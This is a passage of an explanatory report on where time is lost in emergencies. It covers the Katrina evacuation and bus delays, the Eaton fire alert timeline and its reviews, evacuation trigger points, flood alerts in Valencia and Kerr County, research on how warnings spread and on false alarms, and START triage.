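Officials estimated that buses from other parts of the country would take at least 72 hours to arrive. To have them in New Orleans even by the time the outbound lanes closed, someone had to request them by 5 p.m. on Thursday. At that time Katrina was about to hit Florida, and only some of the computer models showed it heading for the stretch of coast that includes New Orleans. The accurate forecast came a day after that deadline. But the estimate may have been too cautious, because when the federal government finally ordered buses, the first ones reached a staging area near the city within five hours.

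### What the levees did

Knabb and colleagues judge that most of New Orleans had winds of only category 1 or 2 on the five-step hurricane scale. The disaster came from the storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore, and from the failure of the levees and floodwalls meant to hold it back. Most breaches happened after water spilled over the top and eroded the far side, but a few walls gave way before the water reached the top.

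At least 588 of the people who died were in neighbourhoods that engineers say would have stayed largely dry if the levees had held. In that case, far fewer people would have died, even with the same late evacuation order. That does not excuse the officials' decisions that weekend, when nobody could rebuild a levee and leaving was the only protection available. They knew the levees might fail, and Nagin said on Sunday that the surge would "most likely" topple the levee system.

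The forecasts could not establish whether the levees would hold. The Hurricane Center's prediction of an 18-to-22-foot surge near the storm's centre proved quite accurate. But its director, Max Mayfield, told officials on Sunday that no model could predict with confidence whether water would top the levees. Weather models also do not assess whether floodwalls have been built properly.

### Waiting for buses and troops

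The levees broke early on Monday. News of the breaches did not reach Washington until midnight, according to the Los Angeles Times, and Blanco said she did not grasp the full consequences until she visited the city on Tuesday morning. On Tuesday some federal officials still hoped that crews could close the breaches quickly.

On Monday Blanco asked for 500 buses from Michael Brown, head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal disaster aid. He agreed, but none came on Tuesday, so she asked again, and on Wednesday she took the request to the White House. FEMA did not ask the US Department of Transportation for buses until 1:45 a.m. on Wednesday. It asked for 455 because, according to a state official, someone at headquarters had thought 500 excessive. The Senate inquiry counts 36 hours between Brown's promise and FEMA's request, although its own timeline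 puts the promise on Monday evening, which would make the gap closer to 30. Brown could not explain the delay. Blanco also said he had told her the buses were standing by, but the House inquiry found no other evidence of this.

Meanwhile, as many as 200 of the transit agency's own buses stood on dry ground at a wharf in the city. The agency never told city officials, who believed the fleet had flooded. The road to the wharf stayed open all week, but nobody tried to get drivers there until Thursday.

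The Superdome lost power on Monday and plumbing on Tuesday, but its general evacuation did not begin until 10 a.m. on Thursday and ended on Saturday. Some bus drivers refused to enter the city because of reports of lawlessness, and other buses filled up on the way with people stranded on highways. About 19,000 people waited until Saturday to leave the Convention Center, which Nagin had opened on Tuesday without supplies.

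The argument over who should command the troops lasted longer but probably did less harm. Blanco and Bush discussed it on Wednesday afternoon. The White House sent her a proposal for a single commander at 11:20 p.m. on Friday, and she declined it at 8:56 the next morning. Ten minutes later, Bush ordered in 7,200 active-duty troops. But National Guard soldiers from several states had already secured the Convention Center on Friday, and the Superdome was almost empty by the time Bush gave the order.

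### How the time was lost

| Period | Hours | Main kind of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast track nears New Orleans (Friday, 10 p.m.) to start of drafting | 14 | Authority delay, much of it overnight and partly required by the staged plan |
| Drafting the mandatory order | 21.5 | Authority delay, with some reaction time |
| Mandatory order to closure of the outbound lanes | 7.5 | None: time left for people to leave |
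| Landfall to Brown's promise of buses | 7.5 | Information delay, while the storm was still passing |
| Promise to FEMA's formal request | 36 | Coordination delay |
| Formal request to first general evacuation from the Superdome | 32 | Resource delay, with some coordination delay |

The Senate counted 36 hours between the promise and the request, which leaves 7.5 hours between landfall and the promise. Resource delay also overlapped with the first three delays, because people without cars could not have left during that time unless someone sent a vehicle.

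Faster thinking could have helped most with the 21.5 hours spent drafting the evacuation order. A quicker team with the same powers could have settled the exemptions by Saturday afternoon, and an AI system could now draft such an order in minutes. Nagin would still have had to accept the risk of lawsuits and find somewhere to send the buses. An order completed before the storm would have saved the same hours without any technology.

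### Would today's forecasts get people out sooner?

For Katrina, the Hurricane Center's average track error was 96 nautical miles at two days, 174 at three and 244 at five. Forecasts have improved since, and AI models, which learn from records of past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere, have recently sped up improvement at longer ranges. The centre's forecasters began consulting one from Google DeepMind in 2025. In preliminary results for that Atlantic season, the DeepMind model's average five-day track error was less than half that of the main US physics-based model. One season is a small sample, and the centre would normally publish verified errors for the 2026 season, which ended on 30 November, in 2027.

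Hurricane Ian, in 2022, suggests that American officials may not act any earlier now. Lee County in Florida ordered people to evacuate the day before landfall, a day later than several counties to the north, where earlier forecasts had centred the threat. Lee County was inside the forecast's range of likely tracks throughout, and more people died there than in any other county. The 2025 season provides no evidence either way, because no hurricane made landfall in the United States that year.

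Longer lead time would help most with the slowest tasks, such as bringing in buses and drivers or emptying nursing homes. Five days before it reached Louisiana, Katrina was a weak tropical storm near the Bahamas. A good forecast that Wednesday would have left time to bring in buses from across the country, but an official would have had to agree to pay for them while the storm might still have gone elsewhere.

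## Why do evacuation orders for wildfires and flash floods come late?

Officials in New Orleans had more than two days to order an evacuation, but wildfires and flash floods often leave only a few hours. The speed of the hazard explains some late orders, but not the one in the deadliest part of the Eaton fire, which burned through Altadena in Los Angeles County, California, in January 2025. People in the western half of Altadena received an evacuation order nine hours after the fire started.

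### The night of the Eaton fire

The fire started at 6:18 p.m. on 7 January in Eaton Canyon, in the mountains above Altadena. County crews had been fighting another large fire, in Pacific Palisades, since that morning. Lake Avenue runs north to south and divides Altadena in two. The county ordered the first evacuations east of it 68 minutes after the fire started. *Officials knew west Altadena at risk hours earlier* (Toohey, Castleman and Fry, 2025) reports that the western side never received a preliminary warning, and that all but one of the fire's 19 deaths occurred there.

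Most of the times below come from the *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026), which the consultancy Citygate Associates wrote for the county. The 10:22 entry comes from a state-commissioned timeline that Toohey and colleagues describe.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:18 p.m. | Fire starts |
| 6:45 | Wind grounds all aircraft |
| 7:26 | First evacuation orders, east of Lake Avenue |
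| 9:00 | Orders extend to the zones bordering Lake Avenue on the east |
| 9:08–9:52 | Fire advances west across the mountainside, unseen by commanders |
| 10:22 | Radio calls begin to report fire spreading toward Lake Avenue |
| 11:24 | Disputed phone call about further evacuations |
| 12:55 a.m. | Sheriff's deputy reports a house on fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 2:18 | Commanders hear by radio that the fire is moving west |
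| 3:00 | Commanders' list of zones reaches the alerting office |
| 3:25 | Evacuation order for west Altadena |
| 5:13 | Main fire front is one block west of Lake Avenue |

### What the commanders knew

Fire commanders rely on aircraft to learn where a fire is and which way it is heading. Computer models of fire spread need the same observations to stay accurate. With the aircraft grounded, commanders had only what people on the ground could see in the dark. At about 1 a.m., the operations chief, who directed the crews in the field, stopped where smoke limited visibility to 50–75 yards. The fire was on a ridge 1,200 feet above.

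FireGuard, a National Guard programme that maps fires from satellite and drone images, recorded the fire's advance west shortly after 9 p.m. It produces a map every 15 to 45 minutes, but commanders did not have the maps that night. If the maps were ready soon after the images were taken, the delay was one of information rather than sensing, because the National Guard knew where the fire was and the people fighting it did not. *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026) reports that the department has since started using FireGuard and is testing a commercial satellite service.

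An earlier fire also misled the commanders. The Kinneloa fire of 1993 burned in the same mountains, moved east at first and destroyed 196 buildings, but firefighters stopped it before it got deep into the communities below. The Eaton fire also moved east at first. Commanders treated the evacuated area between the canyon and Lake Avenue as a buffer and concentrated on the eastern side, where homes were burning. For several hours the Eaton fire looked like the Kinneloa fire, so the quick recognition that Klein and colleagues found in experienced officers may have worked against the commanders in Altadena.

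They were also overloaded. From about 10:15 p.m., dispatchers had no free crews to send, so they passed emergency calls to the operations chief to sort out. At 10:30, the incident commander left to run the response to a third fire, and another team took over. Around midnight, a security supervisor from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory came to the command post to warn that a fire in any of four buildings at the laboratory would be catastrophic, and this occupied commanders for about two hours. Between 1 and 2 a.m., crews were dealing with about 30 building fires.

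At 11:49 p.m. a fire department battalion chief reported a burning building west of Lake Avenue. By 1 a.m. sheriff's deputies had started evacuating some streets there, 78 minutes before the command post began to consider an order for the area. Citygate Associates attribute many of the early fires in Altadena to downed power lines rather than to the main fire. Even if that is right, a burning house endangers its neighbours in hurricane-force wind.

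Nobody at the command post had the sole job of putting these reports together. Citygate Associates recommend appointing such a person at the start of any very dangerous fire. Software could also plot scattered reports on a map, though in this fire it would have needed access to the fire department's and sheriff's radio traffic.

### From the command post to people's phones

In Los Angeles County, fire and sheriff's commanders choose which zones to evacuate and give the list to an Office of Emergency Management representative at the command post. The representative phones or texts a colleague in the county's emergency operations centre, who enters the zones into alerting software called Genasys and sends the message.

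During the January fires, this relay took 20 to 30 minutes, according to the Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025). The previous procedure had taken 30 to 60 minutes. Only four employees had trained on Genasys, which the county had signed up for in November.

In west Altadena, nearly four hours passed between the 10:22 radio calls and the 2:18 radio report. It took another 42 minutes for the list to reach the operations centre, and the relay then took 25 minutes. Even an instant decision at 2:18 would have brought the order forward by at most those 42 minutes.

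Agencies also had trouble sharing what they knew. Los Angeles County (2025) lists unreliable mobile coverage, inconsistent reporting from the field, software platforms that did not connect and a 38-year-old dispatch system. At 11:08 p.m. the county sent an evacuation order for two zones in Sierra Madre, a city east of Altadena. At 11:30 the operations chief texted the incident commander to add the same two zones, and the commander replied a minute later that they were "in the queue". Commanders were tracking orders on a pad of paper, and neither officer seems to have known that this one had gone out.

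Commanders delayed requesting an evacuation of west Altadena because they thought the fire was going the other way. The county's rules on who could order an evacuation were contradictory, but commanders evidently believed they had the authority. Between 9 p.m. and 1 a.m., they requested evacuation orders or warnings for parts of Sierra Madre, Pasadena, Arcadia and Monrovia, and the Office of Emergency Management sent them.

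### Was the order late?

Three reviews reached different conclusions about west Altadena, partly because they addressed different questions. The McChrystal Group, a consulting firm, reported its results to the county in *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025). The Fire Safety Research Institute's *Southern California Fires Timeline Report Released* (2025) announced the timeline that recorded the early radio calls. Citygate Associates examined the commanders' decisions.

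| Review | Commissioned by | Examined | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| McChrystal Group, September 2025 | County Board of Supervisors | Rules, staffing and alerting systems, with 147 people interviewed | No single point of failure, but a series of weaknesses |
| Fire Safety Research Institute, November 2025 | Governor of California's office | Where the fire was and what agencies did, from radio, dispatch records and images | Fire spreading west by 9:30 p.m., almost six hours before the order |
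| Citygate Associates, May 2026 | County, at the fire department's request | What commanders knew and decided, from 14 interviews, phone records and satellite maps | "No failure" to order evacuation sooner |

Only Citygate directly addressed whether commanders should have acted earlier, and it concluded that they would not "reasonably have done so under the circumstances". McChrystal Group did not set out to assign blame, and the institute did not analyse in its timeline why the alerts came late.

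Accounts differ about the 11:24 p.m. phone call between the operations chief and the incident commander. In an extract from the McChrystal review that Los Angeles County published, fire department staff in the field recall suggesting, shortly before midnight, that evacuation orders cover the foothills of Altadena as far west as La Cañada. Staff at the command post did not recall the suggestion. Citygate then found the text messages about Sierra Madre that the operations chief had sent just after the call. They included the phrase "All along the foothill" but did not mention Altadena. McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026), an amendment to the original review, adds the messages to its account but leaves the findings unchanged.

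The messages show that the two officers discussed Sierra Madre in their six-minute call, but not what else they discussed. Citygate argues that an officer who wanted west Altadena evacuated would have raised it again. The two spoke four more times in the next 70 minutes, and neither reported that the subject came up. The inference is reasonable, but it relies partly on the memories of people whose own decisions were under review.

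The reviews also differ on what counts as the fire's arrival. Citygate and the fire department stress that the order went out almost two hours before the main front crossed Lake Avenue. But in Citygate's model, wind-blown embers were landing up to a mile away by 2 a.m. At 2:33 a police officer reported an entire block on fire west of Lake Avenue. Jarvie, in *Report criticizes L.A. County wildfire response*, counts at least 14 reports of fire in west Altadena in the dispatch logs before the order, so the order came late for the people living there.

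Citygate had a reason to be gentle with the county. The fire department had asked for the review, and the county had earlier hired the firm to help carry out the recommendations of its own report on the 2018 Woolsey fire. In LAist's *New report on Eaton Fire evacuation alerts finds ‘no failure’ by officials*, Zaire Calvin, an Altadena resident whose sister died in the fire, called the Citygate report another "slap in the face". Still, Citygate published a detailed timeline that provides much of the evidence against its conclusion. The report makes a good case that commanders sincerely believed the fire was moving east, but a much weaker one that they had no reason to question that belief before 2:18.

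Later state inquiries have been more critical. The Fire Safety Research Institute's second report, in October 2026, affirmed failures by city and county agencies to plan, communicate and respond, according to *State Investigation Affirms Failures of LA City, County Response* (2026). *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026) reports that in December the state auditor cited delayed alerts and gaps in planning for the Eaton and Palisades fires.

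California's attorney general is investigating whether the Eaton Fire response had unequal effects by race, disability or age, according to Bloomberg Government's *LA County’s Eaton Fire Response to Be Investigated by Bonta* (2026). West Altadena is historically Black. Citygate found no sign that commanders based their decisions on race, but a response can have unequal effects that no one intended.

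Jarvie points out that the report on the Woolsey fire had already found confused evacuation messages, too little training and too little use of alerting tools in Los Angeles County. During the 2025 fires, the county's Office of Emergency Management had 37 employees for more than 10 million residents, while New York City had more than 200 for 8.5 million. The office's director said it needed more money and staff. Art Botterell, a former state emergency official, thought the larger problem was that several departments shared responsibility for evacuation and none was in charge of it.

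### Trigger points

An evacuation trigger point is a line or landmark that officials choose in advance. When the fire reaches it, they order people to leave. They don't have to judge at that moment whether the danger is great enough, because they already did so when they chose the trigger point.

The minimum distance between the line and the community depends on how fast the fire moves and how long people need:

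*distance = speed of the fire × time to issue the order and get everyone out*

If a town needs three hours to evacuate and the fire moves at two miles an hour, the line that triggers the order must be at least six miles away. At five miles an hour, it must be at least 15 miles away. Fire travels faster with the wind and uphill, so the line must be farthest from town in the direction from which fire would arrive fastest.

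Thomas Cova and colleagues developed a way to draw these rings by computer in the mid-2000s. The program divides the map into small squares and estimates how long fire would take to spread from each square to the next. It works backwards from the town to find the quickest route for a fire starting in any square. The squares from which fire could reach the town within three hours form the three-hour ring.

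An evacuation trigger line in the mountains above west Altadena would have helped only if someone had seen the fire cross it. Citygate notes that fire-spread models do not work in built-up areas, where much of the fire spread from house to house. When officials cannot track a fire, they need a trigger they can still observe, such as wind speed, the grounding of aircraft or an evacuation order in a neighboring area.

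Los Angeles County has now adopted a rule of the last kind, according to *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations* (Nicchitta, 2026). Whenever the fire department orders a zone to evacuate, the neighbouring zones receive a warning. The rule would have warned the zones just across Lake Avenue at about 9 p.m., more than six hours before their evacuation order. The rest of west Altadena would have been warned then only if someone had extended the warning further. The rule will also produce more false alarms. If the fire had kept moving east, people across Lake Avenue would have prepared to leave unnecessarily.

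### Fires too fast for any order

A trigger point cannot work if the fire starts closer to the community than the trigger point itself. In Kinneloa Mesa, next to Altadena, the evacuation order came 68 minutes after the fire started, and several houses were burning about 75 minutes after the order. A community that needs three hours to evacuate could not have finished by then, even if the order had gone out the moment the fire started.

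In August 2023, a fire destroyed Lahaina, on the Hawaiian island of Maui, and killed 102 people, according to the Associated Press. It also started very close to homes, at the edge of town, shortly before 3 p.m. The county sent an evacuation alert to phones more than an hour later, after wind had cut power and much of the mobile network. Nobody sounded the outdoor sirens. Maui's emergency chief later said he had feared residents would take them for a tsunami warning and head uphill, toward the fire. An earlier alert might have saved some people, but many had only minutes and few roads out.

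For fires like these, officials can ask people to leave before any fire starts, based on a wind forecast, or they can prepare refuges inside the town. Leaving early is safer, but most days of dangerous wind pass without a major fire.

### Two floods with earlier warnings

Forecasters can often give hours of warning of the rain that causes a flash flood. At about 7:30 a.m. on 29 October 2024, Spain's weather agency issued a red warning, its highest level, for parts of Valencia province. The regional government sent an alert to phones at 8:11 p.m., more than 12 hours later. By then floodwater had already swept through towns south of the city of Valencia. About 230 people died in the province.

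The red warning covered a wide area and did not show which streets would flood, so the 12-hour gap overstates how long officials had a clear reason to act. But the regional emergency committee started meeting at 5 p.m. and took more than three hours to send the alert. Regional officials blamed the river authority, which had sent no message about the rising Poyo ravine for about two and a half hours that afternoon. The investigating judge rejected this excuse because officials could have learned of the flooding from emergency calls and television. She provisionally found that the alert was late, that its content was wrong, and that the deaths were avoidable. The alert told people to avoid travelling but not to move to upper floors, and many of the victims died on ground floors or in garages.

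In Kerr County, Texas, on 4 July 2025, the delay was shorter but came in the middle of the night. The US National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning at 1:14 a.m. and raised it to a flash flood emergency, its most severe message, at 4:03. At 4:22 a firefighter asked the sheriff's dispatchers to send an alert through CodeRED, the county's phone system. A dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it. Some residents received the alert about an hour later, and others did not get it until after 10 a.m. More than 110 people died in the county, including 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp on the Guadalupe River.

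The wait for the supervisor was authority delay, but more time had passed before anyone asked for an alert. At a legislative hearing in Kerrville later that month, the county's emergency coordinator testified that he had been ill and asleep when the flood began. The county's top elected official had been out of town. A rule that automatically sent a local alert after any flash flood warning could have saved about three hours without either official having to act.

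It is harder to tell how many lives that would have saved. The Weather Service, which did not need local approval, had already sent its own warning to phones at 1:14 a.m. Some people had no signal or slept through it, and Camp Mystic did not let campers keep phones. The county had no sirens along the river. People who read the warning still had to decide, in the dark, whether to leave for higher ground.

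## What do people do between receiving a warning and acting on it?

People in Kerr County who read the 1:14 a.m. flash flood warning had to work out whether it applied to them before they could decide what to do. Almost everyone who receives a warning does something similar, and sociologists have studied the process since the 1950s.

### From hearing a warning to acting on it

*Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) draws on more than 200 studies to describe the sequence most people follow. They hear the warning, understand it, believe it, conclude that it applies to them, choose what to do and then do it. Some people skip steps or take them in a different order, and each new message can start the sequence again.

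People can stop at any point between receiving a warning and acting on it. They may have the television on without listening to it. When they hear "flood", one person may picture a wall of water and another ankle-deep water. Some believe the river will flood but assume the water won't reach their street. A missing pet can keep a family at home even after they have decided to leave.

At every step people also check what they have heard. They ring relatives, watch what the neighbours are doing and turn on the news. According to Mileti and Sorensen, this checking is the main reason telephone lines become busy after a warning. The National Academies use the term "milling" for this checking only, and exclude the time people spend packing and gathering the family.

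### Why people check first

Checking a warning before acting on it is usually a sensible response to an incomplete message, though it can look like apathy. Mileti and Sorensen note that most warnings reach more people who are safe than people who are in danger, so someone who knows nothing else has good reason to wonder whether a warning is meant for them. Leaving may also mean losing a day's wages or paying for a hotel. People who get a vague warning can't tell from it whether the water is hours away, in which case a few minutes on the phone are a small loss by comparison, or minutes away, in which case the delay can be fatal.

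Panic is much rarer than officials fear. Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, argue that people panic only under unusual conditions, when they are in a closed space, face an obvious and immediate threat of death, and can see that not everyone will get out in time. When officials withhold details to keep people calm, people have more to check before they act.

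Unclear information can also make too many people leave. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, more than ten times as many people evacuated as officials had advised to leave, and 83% of the evacuees gave confusing and conflicting information as a reason.

### How a warning spreads

Checking also helps spread the warning. A woman who phones her brother to ask whether he is leaving may be the first person to tell him about the flood. In the emergencies for which Mileti and Sorensen found figures, a median of 38% of the people warned first heard from someone they knew or met rather than through official channels or the media. *Emergency Warning Dissemination in a Multiplex Social Network* (Koll, Lindell and colleagues, 2023) compares the spread of a warning to an epidemic in which people are infectious while they are milling, that is, checking the warning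 before they act.

A simple model combines a broadcast term with a word-of-mouth term:

*dn/dt = (a + b × n) × (1 − n)*

Here *n* is the share of people already warned, *t* is the time in minutes, and *dn/dt* is the share newly warned per minute. The broadcast rate, *a*, is the chance that sirens, phones or television reach an unwarned person in a given minute. The word-of-mouth rate, *b*, is the chance that an unwarned person would hear from somebody else in that minute if everyone else already knew. *b* is multiplied by *n* because only people who know can pass the warning on. *1 − n* is the share of people still unwarned.

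If nobody knows at the start, the share warned after *t* minutes is:

*n(t) = (1 − e^(−(a+b)t)) / (1 + (b/a) × e^(−(a+b)t))*

Without word of mouth, the curve climbs fastest at the start and then flattens. Smaldino's *Models of Social Dynamics* describes the same shape for people who adopt something independently of one another. When *b* is larger than *a*, the curve is S-shaped. It rises slowly at first, steepens as more people pass the warning on, and flattens when few are left to tell.

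In a town of 10,000 people where *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.05, the broadcast reaches about 100 people in the first minute. After half an hour, 4,570 people know about the warning. In the next minute, the broadcast reaches 1% of the 5,430 who don't, or 54 people, while word of mouth reaches about 124.

| Minutes after the warning goes out | Share warned by broadcast alone | Share warned with word of mouth |
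|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 12% |
| 30 | 26% | 46% |
| 60 | 45% | 86% |
| 90 | 59% | 97% |

Broadcasting alone would take 230 minutes to warn 90% of the town, and adding word of mouth would cut this to 67. Doubling the broadcast rate would then cut it to 50 minutes, and doubling the word-of-mouth rate instead would cut it to 42. In a town like this one, a message that stopped people from talking to each other could slow the spread of the warning, even if everyone who received it left sooner.

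The rates in this example are invented. The equation also assumes that the warning can eventually reach everyone, but some people are asleep or out of range. *Diffusion of emergency warning*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, therefore sets a maximum reach for each warning system, depending on where people are likely to be at each time of day. It finds that a single technology is adequate if the public has about an hour. For faster hazards, it favours sirens combined with either automatic phone calls or radios that sound an alarm when they receive a signal. The study predates smartphones.

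Some people who receive a warning never pass it on. Siam and colleagues cite a flood survey in which 22% of respondents told their neighbours and 16% told relatives. In Koll and colleagues' simulations of two towns on the Oregon coast, most of the town eventually heard a warning only if the probability that people shared it was above a threshold of about 1 to 5%. The threshold was lower when the first broadcast reached more people. Even above the threshold, the warning may spread too slowly to reach everyone before the hazard does.

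### Measured times

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *HEC-LifeSim 2.0 Technical Reference Manual*, which accompanies software that estimates flood deaths, lists how long a first warning took to reach almost everyone in past emergencies.

| Event | Time of day | Time to warn nearly everyone | First warned by word of mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eruption of Mount St Helens, town of Toutle | Morning | 2 hours | 58% |
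| Chemical fire, Nanticoke, Pennsylvania | Night | 3 hours | 38% |
| Chemical accident, West Helena, Arkansas | Day | 3 hours | 46% |
| Flood, Abilene | Day | More than 6 hours | 24% |
| Flood, Fillmore | Day | More than 6 hours | 37% |
| Volcanic ash from Mount St Helens, Spokane | Day | 9 hours | 52% |
| Chlorine leak, Graniteville, South Carolina | Night | 12 hours | 24% |

These times do not show how fast the technology could have worked. In Spokane, authorities issued no official warning. In a slow flood, authorities may have seen no need to hurry. In Nanticoke, they evacuated the town in stages, starting the last stage 82 minutes after the first. The studies also counted different populations, so small differences between events mean little.

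The records can also conflict. After a train derailed in Confluence, Pennsylvania, in 1987, officials said they had evacuated the town's 986 residents in 45 minutes, but the manual lists a warning time of four hours. Officials may have stopped counting too early, or the two figures may measure different things.

Nanticoke also shows how much the time of day can matter. The town had sirens because it lies near a nuclear power plant. In a test just before noon in 1986, 76.5% of the people polled heard them. During the chemical fire the following March, the sirens sounded at 2:21 a.m. and gave only 34% of people their first warning. Some of the others may have heard the sirens after somebody warned them, so the difference in how many people heard the sirens is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

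Researchers have timed people's departures less often than the spread of warnings. NIST's investigation of the World Trade Center attack on 11 September 2001 looked at people below the impact area in the north tower, who had felt the building shake. It found that they took a median of 3 minutes to start leaving on most floors and 5 minutes on the floors nearest the impact. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, the government surveyed 870 tsunami survivors. About 57% had left as soon as the shaking stopped, 31% had done something else first, and 11% had left only when the wave had almost reached them. The survey could not include people who died, so it probably understates how many left late. Hurricane evacuations are much slower, and the one before Katrina took more than a day.

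The urgency of the hazard explains much of this range. People have less to check when they can see or feel the hazard, and they have time to wait when they know it is days away.

### Do longer messages reduce checking?

When US authorities began sending emergency alerts to mobile phones in 2012, each message could hold only 90 characters. The first phone alert for the 2013 flood in Boulder, Colorado, named the hazard, the sender and an end time, but identified the place only as "this area". It advised people to avoid flood areas and check local media. This sent them to look for more information, which is one reason people delay acting on a warning.

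According to the National Academies, people respond better when a warning tells them what to do, when to do it, which places are at risk, what the hazard could do to them and who is sending the message. In *Milling and Public Warnings* (2018), Michele Wood, Dennis Mileti and colleagues tested whether fuller messages also reduce checking. Participants read randomly assigned versions of an alert about an imaginary emergency, ranging from 90 to 1,380 characters, then rated how well they understood it, how much they believed it and whether they would look for more information before acting. Those who read the longer versions said they understood them better and were less inclined to look for more information.

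In related research, 31 people thought aloud while reading short alerts about an imaginary nuclear explosion. Many found the messages confusing, hard to believe and frightening.

The experiments are good evidence that a message's content affects what people understand. They are weaker evidence about how many minutes a fuller message would save, because participants sat safely at a screen and only said what they would do. Phone alerts in the United States have allowed up to 360 characters since 2019, about a quarter of the length of the longest version tested. Mileti and Peek maintain that no study has found a warning too long for people's attention, but also write that too much detail may be overwhelming.

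Officials often leave out important information anyway. In *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2024), Olson, Sutton and colleagues examined alerts from 2012 to 2022 and found that most lacked at least one of the five kinds of content. They did not study how people responded, so their findings don't show how much faster people would have left if the alerts had been complete.

### What happened below Oroville Dam

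On 12 February 2017, engineers feared that the emergency spillway of Oroville Dam in California would fail, and sheriffs in three counties told people downstream to leave. This was a rare test of modern alerts in a real evacuation. The spillway held, which made it easier to survey residents afterwards. In *Warning Issuance, Diffusion and Public Protective Action Initiation*, Sorensen and Mileti (2018) analysed 835 questionnaires from about one in six of the households they contacted.

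Newer technology spread the warning more slowly than some researchers and emergency managers had expected. In Butte County, nearest the dam, 34% of people got their first warning through official texts, recorded calls and other modern channels, and 37% got it from somebody they knew or met. Social media accounted for about 3%. These results come from towns and rural areas in 2017, and people in a large city today might rely more on their phones.

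Sorensen and Mileti could not accurately measure the delay between warning and departure, because just over half of the Butte County respondents reported receiving their first evacuation message before the sheriff issued the order at 4:21 p.m. Some probably misremembered the time, and others may have counted news coverage of the dam, which had been running for five days, as an evacuation message. Some respondents did leave before the order.

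People in Butte County whose first warning came from an official in person received 0.7 further messages on average, compared with 2.9 for those who first heard from television. The difference could mean that a clear first warning from a trusted person reduces checking. But only 13 people were first warned in person by an official, and officials may have gone to those in the most danger, who had the least time to wait for another message.

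A preliminary analysis in the symposium volume *Book of Full Papers* estimated that just under 70% of people downstream of the dam evacuated. Sorensen and Mileti were surprised that people nearest the dam did not start leaving sooner.

### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

Officials worry that people will stop responding if warnings prove wrong too often. Mileti and Sorensen accepted in 1990 that this could happen in some cases, but found that research had not shown it to be true of warnings in general. Mileti and Peek distinguish between false alarms that officials explain and those they don't. People may respond just as well next time if a hurricane turns away and officials explain why they ordered an evacuation, but they learn to ignore sirens that keep going off by mistake without explanation.

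Later tornado research is more mixed. Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), compared parts of the United States with different rates of false alarms. They estimated that tornadoes kill 12 to 29% more people where the false-alarm ratio is one standard deviation higher. This is the best reason to take the worry seriously, because it concerns actual deaths. But the study did not observe how people responded to warnings, so it can't establish that they ignored them.

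Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). Respondents' estimates of how often warnings were false were unrelated to the actual rate in their county, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to say they would take shelter. If people do not notice the local false-alarm rate, it seems unlikely to discourage them from acting on warnings. However, people may not do what they say they will do in a survey.

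These studies suggest that occasional false alarms do little harm if officials explain them, while frequent ones may cost lives. Technical errors are probably worse than forecasts that turn out wrong, because people learn nothing about the hazard from them. On 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County sent an evacuation warning meant for one neighbourhood to phones across the county. This was a sending error, like Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018. The county's emergency director publicly asked residents not to turn off alerts. Anyone who turns them off will miss the next warning, even if they would have trusted it.

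False alarms may affect officials more than the public, since fear of raising one was a reason against warning people in Thailand in 2004 and in St. Bernard Parish before Katrina.

### What a better message cannot shorten

A clear warning can save people time finding out what the hazard is, whether they are in its path and what to do, but they will still do some checking. Mileti and Peek find that people want to hear from several sources, and may wait for a second, third or fourth official warning unless the first explains why they must act immediately. Sending the same message through several channels at once can meet some of that need. If an official or a machine decided to issue the warning sooner, people would start checking sooner but take just as long.

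Gathering the family takes time even when everyone believes the warning. The National Academies report that people are less likely to act until their immediate family is together, which may mean driving home from work or fetching children from school. In the Japanese survey, 22% of the people who did something else before leaving went home, and 21% went to find or fetch relatives. Three-quarters of the people warned at Oroville were already at home, because it was a Sunday. On a weekday, many more people would probably have had to travel across town first.

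Preparation can remove some of these trips. In the Army Corps manual, a questionnaire for emergency managers covers whether their warnings would tell parents what to do about children still at school. Telling parents that "buses have taken the children to the college" saves them a journey, but only if a school has arranged the buses. People who have already packed food and clothing should also be able to leave sooner. Those without a car or fuel will still have to find them, however the warning is worded.

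In the hypothetical river town, the household reached safety 35 minutes after the water arrived. Suppose it spent 45 of its 120 minutes of milling on checking, 35 on collecting the children and 40 on packing. A perfect message that removed all the checking would get the family out with 10 minutes to spare. A more realistic message that halved the checking would leave them about 12 minutes late. If the school had also moved the children to safety and the message said so, they would have about 22 minutes to spare.

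## Where is time lost when many people are injured at once?

Emergency services call an event a mass-casualty incident when more people are injured than the responders present can treat at once. After a bombing, a shooting or a train crash, the time that matters is from the injury until someone stops the bleeding and, for the most badly injured, until they reach an operating theatre. Responders have to get to the injured, work out who needs help first, treat them, carry them out and drive them to hospital.

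### How triage works

Triage means sorting injured people by how urgently they need treatment. One common method, START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), dates from the 1980s in California. The responder goes through these checks in order and stops as soon as one of them settles the category:

1. People who can walk get a green tag, for minor injuries.
2. If someone is not breathing, the responder opens the airway. Those who start to breathe get a red tag, for immediate treatment, and those who don't get a black one, for dead or beyond help.
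3. People taking more than 30 breaths a minute get a red tag.
4. So do people with no pulse at the wrist, or whose fingernail takes more than two seconds to regain its colour after being pressed.
5. People who can't follow a simple instruction also get a red tag. Everyone else gets a yellow one and can wait.

Trainers usually allow 30 to 60 seconds per person.

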